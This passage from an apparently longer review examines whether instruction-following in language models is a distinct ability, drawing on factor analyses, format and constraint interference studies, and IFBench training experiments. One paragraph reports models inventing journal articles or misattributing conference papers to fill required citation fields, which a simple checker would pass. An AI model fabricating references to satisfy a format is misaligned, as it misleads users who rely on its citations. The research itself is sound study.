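Broader evidence comes from factor analysis of scores from hundreds of models. Psychologists use this method on human tests. It starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain them. If people who do well on one school exam tend to do well on all the others, a single factor may be enough to explain the correlations.

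When there is one factor, a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in the scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for a loading of 0.9 and 25% for a loading of 0.5.

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed the scores of 1,543 models on the six tests of a public leaderboard. These are the loadings after the leaderboard's correction for lucky guesses:

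| Test | What it covers | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning and language tasks | 0.970 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | 0.954 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science questions | 0.634 |
| IFEval | Compliance with constraints | 0.595 |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 0.568 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.521 |

IFEval's loading of 0.595 means that about 65% of the variation in its scores lies outside the common factor. The mathematics and story tests have even lower loadings, so a low loading doesn't distinguish compliance from the other abilities tested. If IFEval's loading were enough to show that compliance is separate from general ability, the mathematics test's loading would show the same for competition mathematics.

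The loadings also imply a clear link between compliance and knowledge. If IFEval and MMLU-Pro are related only through the common factor, their expected correlation is the product of their loadings, about 0.57 (0.595 × 0.954). Models' scores on one test would then account for about a third of the variation in their scores on the other.

Federiakin then looked for relationships that the common factor didn't explain. Before the correction for guessing, IFEval had leftover correlations of −0.207 with GPQA, −0.162 with MuSR and 0.123 with mathematics. Among models equal on the common factor, those that did better on IFEval tended to do slightly worse on GPQA. Federiakin suggests that models tend to excel either at IFEval or at GPQA and MuSR, but not both.

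There is little sign here that knowledge and compliance compete. When the common factor and the leftover part are combined, IFEval and GPQA have a correlation of about 0.41. Models that did better on one generally did better on the other, though less strongly than the factor alone would predict. The negative link with GPQA in the leftover part dropped out of the final analysis after the correction for guessing, which left only a weak one with MuSR (−0.107). MuSR consists of problems such as murder mysteries, in which the story supplies the facts, so the remaining link is between compliance and reasoning.

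A more recent analysis found a much closer connection between compliance and knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, collected by Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The instruction-following test, which was IFBench rather than IFEval, had a loading of 0.861 on this factor, higher than MMLU-Pro (0.825) and Humanity's Last Exam (0.768), another very hard test of academic questions.

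MMLU-Pro appears in both analyses, which allows a rough comparison. Its expected correlation with the compliance test was 0.57 in Federiakin's data and is about 0.71 here (0.861 × 0.825). The difference could come from the use of IFBench instead of IFEval, or from the models, since the two samples were collected for different leaderboards more than a year apart. A sample ranging from very weak to very strong models also tends to produce higher correlations than a sample of similar models. About a quarter of the variation in IFBench scores is unexplained, and some of that will be measurement error.

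### The effect of model size

A common factor isn't necessarily an ability. A factor analysis of children's heights and weights would find one strong factor, mostly reflecting the children's ages. Age is a confounder here, a third variable that affects both height and weight. For language models, the obvious candidate for a confounder is model size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies a standard factor analysis to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The number of parameters predicted about 47% of the differences between models on that factor, although the analysis had no information about size. Kearns concludes that the factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. The study shows that a factor found with this method may reflect scale,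 but it provides no direct evidence about instruction-following because none of the 19 tasks tests compliance.

Kearns also tried to remove the effect of size by predicting each model's score on each task from its number of parameters and then correlating what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the relationship, but among models of equal size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. This isn't surprising, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text their developers trained them on and how good that text was.

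There is another reason to doubt that the dominant factor was only size. When Kearns used a model that included the number of parameters and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits of 0% and 100%, no factor dominated any more, and the two largest explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But analysing the rescaled scores without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

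MathIF provides a small test with size held constant, because six of its models have about 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Compliance | Unconstrained mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81% | 72.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.62% | 71.43% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.24% | 70.95% |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 35.95% | 59.29% |
| s1-32B | 20.95% | 62.86% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47% | 65.48% |

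Size can't explain why the first model complied almost three times as often as the last. The top three models for compliance were also the top three for mathematics, in the same order. Among the other three, the less a model complied, the better it did at mathematics. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, but they show that two models of equal size can differ greatly in compliance while being fairly similar at mathematics.

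### Distinct abilities that rise together

Reading and arithmetic are different skills, but both improve with schooling, so scores in the two will be strongly correlated across all the pupils in a school. A pupil who misses a term of mathematics lessons may still fall behind in arithmetic alone. The correlation describes how the two skills usually develop in that school, and doesn't show that they are the same skill or that one can't improve without the other.

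Knowledge and compliance scores could rise together across the models on a leaderboard because both depend on the developer's budget, even if nothing inside a model connected the two abilities. A developer with more money can afford a bigger network, more pretraining text and more careful post-training. The bigger network and extra text probably add most to the model's knowledge, and the post-training adds most to its compliance.

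Low correlations are also ambiguous. A test with few questions or unreliable scoring will correlate weakly with other tests, even those of the same ability. IFEval's modest loading could partly reflect differences in how developers trained for its 25 constraint types. If only one of two developers trained on similar prompts, their models' scores would differ for a reason that has little to do with general ability or with compliance with other kinds of constraints.

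Experiments that change a model's training avoid most of these difficulties because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Mathematics training left Qwen2.5-7B with the same number of parameters, yet one score rose sharply while the other fell. A correlation of 0.57 or 0.71 across other models doesn't contradict that result, because it reflects the training that developers usually choose, not everything that training can do. A high MMLU-Pro score alone is a reasonable basis for expecting a model to comply better than average, but a much less reliable one if the developer has since trained the model heavily on mathematics.

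## Whether a constraint and a question interfere in one answer

Two separate abilities can still interfere with each other. Most adults can add up a restaurant bill and hold a conversation, but they make more mistakes with the bill if they do both at once.

In the same way, a constraint interferes with a question if a model gets the question right less often when the prompt includes the constraint. To measure this, researchers must ask the same questions with and without the constraint and count the right answers, whether or not the responses complied. Fu and colleagues did this for mathematics and found that nearly all the models they tested gave fewer right answers with a constraint. Research on knowledge questions has mostly used a less direct measure.

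### Knowledge questions with an extra instruction

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions from five datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MathQA (word problems), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and Winogrande (sentences with a blank to fill). In the baseline test, the model only has to give the label of the correct option, such as "B". The benchmark's 13 types of instruction change what the model should print. For example, it may have to print the option's text in capitals or backwards, add one to a numerical answer, or list the wrong options in order.

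Murthy and colleagues tested 19 models and let them all reason before answering. They counted a final response as correct only if it exactly matched the expected text, ignoring details such as stray spaces and quotation marks.

This strict scoring let them sort many failures automatically. One Winogrande question describes Samantha, who kept to a diet, and Sarah, who didn't, and the model has to decide which of them ate chicken and broccoli all week. The extra instruction is to add "Date" to the end of the answer.

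| Output | Right person | "Date" added | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamanthaDate | yes | yes | none |
| Samantha | yes | no | instruction |
| SarahDate | no | yes | knowledge |
| Sarah | no | no | both |

Llama-3.1-8B answered "Samantha", so it had the fact but didn't follow the instruction. For each question, Murthy and colleagues listed which outputs would show an instruction error and which would show a knowledge error. These lists covered about 80% of all errors. The rest were unexpected outputs, which often meant a more serious failure.

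All the models scored much lower with the instructions than on the baseline:

| Model | Label only | With an instruction | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.83 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.03 | 90% |

A response scores only if it gets both the answer and the instruction right, so these drops don't measure interference. GPT-4o's score would have fallen just as far if it had known the answers as well as before but failed to follow the instruction 36% of the time. Murthy and colleagues found that the strongest models made relatively few knowledge errors but many instruction errors.

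Some of the instructions are also hard in themselves. One kind asks the model to build a string from the last character of every option, so the model doesn't need to know which option is correct. GPT-4o still scored about 0.63. Errors in the answer key may partly explain the low score. In the paper's example, the model has to sort the options 124%, 120%, 96%, 90% and 64% alphabetically, then take their last digits. That gives 04406, but the expected output is 40604, which has the digits in their original order.

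A defender of the narrow view can set aside most of these results because the instructions, like those of Farajidizaji and Raina, change which response is correct. Many of the instructions also aren't modular. For example, an instruction to list the wrong options requires a question that has options.

The results for distractors, which are instructions that don't apply to the question, are harder to dismiss. In one prompt, the question is how to winterize windows, and the instruction is to add one to the answer if it is a number. The correct option is about weather stripping, so the model should print it unchanged. Murthy and colleagues report that, compared with just printing the correct option's text, distractors lowered scores by 5–10% for Llama models, 10–15% for the frontier models, and 20–30% for Phi and Qwen models.

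Instructions to reverse the text or change its case caused even larger drops, of 35% for frontier models and 55–75% for others, but some of these instructions partly applied to the answer. A model may also have kept the right answer and wrongly carried out the instruction. Even so, an instruction that required nothing often changed the output. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

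### Constraints the model had already met

A constraint might lower accuracy simply because it rules out the way a model would normally solve the problem. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* excludes this explanation by taking the constraints from the model's own correct solutions. If a model solved a problem in six sentences, for instance, the new prompt could require six sentences. The researchers added five such constraints to each task and measured how often the model still succeeded:

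SustainScore = P(right with constraints | right without constraints)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its successes in mathematics and 92.6% in coding, but only 85.0% on questions that require combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B kept 38.2% in coding. In a separate test with mathematics problems, eight models included the required keywords more than 94% of the time on average, but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before, a loss that a keyword check would not detect.

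The scores exaggerate the interference, though. They cover only tasks that the model got right the first time, so any change to the prompt can lower the score but not raise it. The researchers also tested six models on mathematics problems reworded to be longer, without added constraints. Qwen3-32B kept 95.5% of its successes on these and 91.3% with the constraints, so about half of its loss came from the rewording. Rewording accounts for roughly half of the loss or more in five of the six models, although the researchers call its effect negligible. The constraints themselves lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points.

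The researchers also inspected 50 of the failures by hand and found that some had little to do with reasoning, because the model had worked out the right solution but left out a unit or used the wrong pattern for the answer.

### Whether asking for JSON makes answers worse

Most research on interference is about data formats such as JSON, because other software often has to read a model's output. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary text with JSON, XML and YAML. It found that format requirements generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks but sometimes raised them on classification, where a format can limit the model to the allowed labels.

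On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.99% in ordinary text and 74.70% when the prompt asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its score fell to 49.25%. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell further, from 86.51% to 23.44%. But a program couldn't parse about 60% of Claude's JSON responses, so Claude probably had more trouble with JSON than with arithmetic.

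The order of the fields mattered too. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model generates text from start to finish, so it gave its answer before doing any visible working.

Kurt argued in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for text and JSON weren't comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON, naming a tool or listing any fields. Kurt also criticised using a second model to extract the answers. On one set of text responses, a strict pattern search found the right answer in 35% of cases, the second model in 57% and a more flexible search in 61%. The extraction method could therefore change the score for the same responses by as much as 26 percentage points.

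Kurt reran three of the tasks with Llama-3-8B and better prompts. Accuracy was slightly higher with an enforced structure on all three (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). Kurt works for .txt, a company that promotes structured output, but published the code. The last-letter task had 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions. Kurt's comparison on that task also used a JSON prompt in both conditions, so it tested whether enforcing the format does harm, not whether asking for it does.

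Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, matched the prompts more carefully. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in JSON, XML and YAML and report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged by a stricter and a looser statistical threshold. Only two comparisons passed the stricter threshold. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. About one of the 24 would be expected to pass by chance. The study could have missed an effect of a point or two, but it found nothing like the large drops of 2024.

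### Asking for a format and enforcing it

There are two ways to get JSON from a model. A developer can ask for it in the prompt, which is an ordinary constraint that the model may break. Or the developer can use constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would make the output invalid. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule for each step, which in simpler notation is:

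*p*′(*t*) ∝ *p*(*t*) × valid(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and valid(*t*) is 1 if the format allows that token next and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∝ means the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the format requires a digit, and the model gives "The" a probability of 60%, "4" 30% and "5" 10%. Blocking "The" leaves 75% for "4" and 25% for "5". The output complies because the software blocks every alternative, not because the model followed an instruction.

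Lee and colleagues separately measured how requesting a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy.

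More individual answers changed than the drop in average accuracy suggests. Of the questions that the models got right in free text, 24.1% went wrong when the prompt specified a format. That is about 15 questions in every 100 (0.241 × 61.5), yet accuracy fell by only about four points, so around 11 others must have gone from wrong to right. A measure like SustainScore, which follows only the answers that were right at first, would leave out those 11.

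Three of the four closed models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. However, when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. This did not happen with enforced JSON.

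*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with most of the loss coming from enforcing JSON rather than asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 points in three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 25.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 in Qwen3-8B. The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement, since Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama-3.1-8B. They did test Qwen3-8B, and enforcing JSON lowered its accuracy by only about four points.

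*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcing a format in software shouldn't hurt performance if the prompt already describes that format, because the software then blocks only invalid outputs. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt matched the enforced format. But the paper agrees that reasoning inside JSON can be less accurate than reasoning in free text.

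The format's design also makes a large difference. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models a JSON template with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, and each step with a check. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with the template (88.7%) as without it (89.3%). Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5% with the template, and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. On easy problems, no model's score changed by more than four points.

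Fan also asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose to check whether the long instructions caused the drop. Haiku scored 80.7%, so the instructions lowered its score by 8 points and the JSON lowered it by another 28. Much of the 28-point drop occurred because Haiku reached the response length limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini's drop remained when Fan raised the limit so that no response was cut off.

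Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy when a model has little spare capacity. This fits the difference between easy and hard problems, but Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without the template, so their scores could not have been used to predict which had spare capacity. JSON formats also vary too much to have a single effect on accuracy. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Haiku lost no accuracy on competition mathematics with a format that had only a field for reasoning and one for the answer.

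### Training for compliance and faithfulness to a source

Interference could also arise in training, if teaching a model to follow instructions makes it less factually accurate. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this for faithfulness, meaning how closely a response sticks to a text in the prompt. They trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and to summarise articles, then trained it further on general instruction data. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on tasks that required it to write its own sentences fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

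The reverse happened to Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned for conversation. Training it on passages and articles made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Differences in response length explained only part of either loss.

The experiment measured instruction-following in the broad sense, by having GPT-4 rate how well the models answered open-ended requests. It doesn't show that training a model to obey word limits would make it less faithful. The prompts for the summaries and written answers also included a constraint, which was not to add new information. After instruction training, LLaMA-7B got better ratings for open-ended requests but apparently obeyed that constraint less often, so the conflict was at least partly between two kinds of instruction-following.

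The conflict was also avoidable. Wu and colleagues had a model trained on both kinds of data generate several responses to each prompt, scored the responses for faithfulness and instruction following, and trained the model again on the best ones. This raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% over simply mixing the two kinds of data, without lowering the instruction-following score.

### Which constraints interfere

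The SustainScore experiments included a test with one constraint at a time. These are the percentages of earlier successes that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters kept, on average:

| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Questions that combine facts | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 77.4 |
| Code | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 |

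The type of constraint made little difference in mathematics, but in code, length and keyword constraints did clearly more damage than other types. Requiring or forbidding a word can change what a program does, though it usually leaves an essay's meaning intact.

Limits on length can interfere with answering a question because they leave less room for reasoning or explanation. *Phare* (2025) found that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, which could have skewed this result, so its researchers checked 50 verdicts with the instruction and 50 without, and found three errors in each group. The size of the effect probably depends on the model, since some shorten their answers much more than others. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened large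 models' responses by 60% and small models' by 15%.

Formats can have a similar effect. In Lee and colleagues' study, 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the free-text versions, and answers were least likely to go from right to wrong when their length stayed about the same. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Fan got a similar result with Haiku, which scored 54.3% when it had to reason inside the template and 82.0% when it could reason first.

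A constraint that applies only to the finished text, such as a simple JSON wrapper around an answer the model has already worked out, seems to have little effect on accuracy. Constraints that shorten the model's reasoning, split it into many fields or put the answer before it are much more likely to reduce accuracy.

Reasoning before answering helps less when the constraint is about content and the model doesn't know enough facts that satisfy it. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences. With reasoning off or at its minimum, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's references and 66.0% of Gemini's were real papers that hadn't appeared in a journal. With reasoning on, these figures fell to 13.2% and 26.0%.

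The models achieved some of this improvement by inventing articles or by assigning real conference papers to journals that hadn't published them. The prompt made this more likely because it required the models to fill in every field and gave them no way to say that there were too few suitable articles. On a scale from 0 to 2 for whether the references were genuine, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average from 1.48 to 1.56 but lowered Gemini's from 1.57 to 1.37. A checker that only looked for a journal's name in the right field would have passed the false references and failed an accurate citation of a conference paper.

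## What skills constraints need, and whether compliance carries over to new ones

A constraint can require skill even if it requires no facts. Describing an ice rink in exactly 50 words doesn't require knowing about ice rinks, but a writer who can't count will probably miss the target. A checker for word counts therefore tests counting, and a checker for German tests whether the model can write German. Stolfo and colleagues say that their narrow definition separates instruction-following from knowledge and from skills in particular fields, but it can't separate it from every skill.

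If models have a general ability to follow constraints, it should carry over to types they never trained on. But if they have learned a separate routine for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types, a high IFEval score is poor evidence of how they will handle other types.

### The skills behind the constraints

The examples below come from IFBench, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*.

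| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Counting | Mention at least a set number of different people by name |
| Copying | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |
| Manipulating characters | Write the answer with its letters in reverse order |
| Writing in a given language | Put every *N*th word in French |

Reversing the letters of a word is harder for a language model than it looks, because its tokens are often whole words and it must have learned how each one is spelled. Other constraints combine several skills. To start each word with the next letter of the alphabet, a model has to keep track of the current letter, use the right spellings, and choose words that still make sense together.

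A few of IFBench's tests require factual knowledge. In one, the model must list the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude, sorted from north to south. This is a complete request rather than a modular constraint, and a model with poor knowledge of geography will fail it even if it is good at following instructions.

### The same constraints in 30 languages

Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted IFEval to 30 languages. They changed rules about capital letters for Chinese, which has none, and replaced local references, so that a story about Thanksgiving could become one about Diwali for Indian users. These are some of the average accuracies:

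| Model | English | German | Kazakh | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.7 | 82.5 | 59.0 | 27.6 |

Claude and Llama did equally well in English but were 25 points apart in Yoruba. A ban on commas is the same in either language, so the English score evidently doesn't measure compliance independently of language. Llama may have misunderstood the Yoruba prompts, or it may have understood them but been unable to write Yoruba well enough to control the result. Poor translation can also lower scores. Claude's Yoruba score was 7.1 points lower when Zeng and colleagues used machine-translated prompts instead of localised ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

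Answering in the right language seems to be a separate skill from following other constraints. Aya-expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, followed instructions to answer in a particular language 95.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (95.4%) and far more often than Llama 3.3 70B (82.4%). But its average compliance across all constraints and languages was about 63%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Given a Chinese prompt for a joke in Swahili containing the words "Thursday" and "merge", GPT-4o told a joke in Chinese. Aya answered in Swahili, but the English translation of its answer isn't recognisably a joke.

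### Constraints that models had not seen

Pyatkin and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint but not how to follow constraints in general. They wrote 58 new types, some based on what users had tried with chatbots, and kept only those that a Python function could easily check.

The benchmark combines the new constraints with unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so that models would not have seen the test in training. People checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense for a summary. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

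Scores on IFBench were much lower than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose constraints meant to be challenging. One requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. A model trained on neither benchmark would probably still do better on IFEval, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from overfitting.

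By 2026, the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores had shrunk. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, a difference of 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%.

These scores are weaker evidence that compliance carries over to new constraints than the same scores would have been in 2025. IFBench has been public since July of that year, so developers could have trained later models on its constraints or similar ones.

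### Training with checkers as the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested carry-over by training models themselves, which let them control which constraints the models saw. Their method, IF-RLVR, is reinforcement learning in which checkers supply the reward:

1. Pick a random request from a public fine-tuning dataset.
2. Add one or more constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
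3. Have the model write 16 responses.
4. Run the checkers on each response and calculate its reward.
5. Adjust the weights to make the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types written for training. The reward for a response to a prompt with *n* constraints is:

*R* = Σ *v*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ, summed over *i* = 1 to *n*

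Here *v*ᵢ is the checker's reward for constraint *i*, and *m*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that can make some constraints count for more. If every multiplier and weight is 1 and a pass earns 1, a response that meets two of three constraints gets a reward of 2, so the model gets credit for partial success.

This table shows the effect on a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had any training of this kind:

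| Type of constraint | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
| IFEval: detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 16.1 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 20.7 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |

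The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but response quality fell somewhat. Compliance improved for every constraint type in the table, including those from IFBench, so some of the improvement carried over to new constraints.

It is less clear how far compliance had to carry over, because some of the training constraints closely resemble the test ones. For example, models were trained to include one palindrome, and IFBench tests them on including ten. They were also trained never to repeat a word, which is close to IFBench's limit on how often a word may repeat. One constraint, placing a given keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence, appears in both training and test sets.

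Similarity doesn't fully explain the pattern either. IFTrain has several counting constraints, yet counting improved least of the four IFBench types. IFBench's counting tasks include counting pronouns and conjunctions, which a model has to recognise first. Tülu still had room to improve, since a Qwen2.5 model trained with the same method scored 67.7 on this type.

That Qwen2.5 model started as a base model and learned to reason before answering. It scored lower than Tülu on IFEval (87.8 against 92.2) but higher on IFBench (53.7 against 44.6), so one model can beat another on familiar constraints and still do worse on new ones.

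### What carried over, and what didn't

Pyatkin and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one part of the training at a time. In one, they varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training on up to five or six constraints worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

Another experiment trained models on one range of numbers in the constraints and tested them on another, for example training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Understanding "at most *N* sentences" should carry over to any *N*, so the models seem to have learned partly how to write responses of particular lengths. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as those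 trained on the test range alone, and often better.

The researchers also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the overall IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or detectable format made almost no difference. The format result is weak evidence that skill carries over from other constraints, because Tülu already met 94.2% of the format constraints before this training and had little room to improve. The letter case result is slightly better evidence, because Tülu started at 82.9%. The score on the missing category would be more informative, because each category contributes only part of the overall score.

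A comparison of training methods suggests that much of the learning was specific to the constraint types used in training. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts for IF-RLVR and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. IF-RLVR scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67, a difference of about 54 prompts. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of about four prompts.

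Learning also carried over only partly from one kind of conversation to another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.3 on IFBench. Training on single prompts raised this to 45.9, while training only on conversations in which the model had to rewrite an earlier answer to fit a constraint raised it to 34.7.

Other training data gives mixed results. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on IFTrain barely improved scores on LIFT-Bench, which requires particular content in each section of a document. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report substantial carry-over in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* from training on 1,000 expert-written prompts. Most were for professional tasks such as business writing and scheduling, and each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria for an LLM judge to check.

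Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these prompts raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts of the same kind by 15.5 percentage points. Its score also rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations, although all the training prompts were single messages. Keeping track of many requirements would explain this if it is a skill that all these tests share. But the two benchmarks also grade responses against written criteria, so the gains don't show that the model would improve at reversing letters.

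### Many constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that programs can check. The chance of meeting any one constraint fell gradually as their number *k* grew:

rate(*k*) ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Once there were seven constraints, even GPT-5.5, the best model, met all of them together less than half the time.

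These joint results are still better than they would be if constraints failed independently. In that case, a model with a 40.7% chance of meeting each constraint would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). Much of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models together, so single models give a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints when there were six. If its failures were independent, it would meet all six 40% of the time (0.858⁶), but it did so at least 50% of the time. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the expected rate is 33%, and the actual rate was again at least 50%.

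Models can beat the prediction without a special careful mode, because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose a model meets every constraint in half of its six-constraint prompts and meets each constraint 70% of the time in the other half. Its average rate per constraint is 85%, which predicts that it will meet all six in 38% of prompts (0.85⁶). But it meets all six in every easy prompt and in about 12% of the hard ones (0.7⁶), or 56% overall.

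Vasileva also reports better results than independence predicts, but calculates the prediction from pass rates that seem to be averaged over all values of *k*. This makes results appear 26 points better than predicted even for prompts with a single constraint, where no second constraint could have helped.

A more direct test is whether two constraints tend to fail in the same response. Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for 601 pairs, and the average was only 0.067. The exceptions were mostly pairs that depend on the same feature. For example, if the model writes six sentences, it fails both a requirement for five sentences and a requirement that the sentences' first letters spell "DREAM".

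Vasileva concludes that joint success collapses because separate failures accumulate, not because particular constraints interfere with each other. That is probably right about pairs, but it leaves out that each constraint also gets harder in company. The average pass rate for a single constraint fell from about 71% alone to 29% among twelve, and the prompts with more constraints did not contain harder types. The types also reacted very differently:

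| Constraint | Met when alone | Met on average with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | 86% | 30% |
| Use no word twice | 47% | 28% |
| State the response's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid a certain letter | 47% | 51% |

As constraints were added, compliance fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for those on which words or letters to use. Vasileva attributes this to a model having to keep track of structure throughout a response, whereas avoiding a word takes little tracking. Avoiding a letter is unusual because it is hard on its own but no harder when combined with other constraints. Most of the genuine failures came in the first fifth of the response.

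The absolute numbers probably understate what some models can do, because most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which reasoning can use up. When Claude 4.7 Opus was given 16,384 tokens, it rose from tenth place to second. Asking models to plan before writing didn't help them handle more constraints.

### One ability or several

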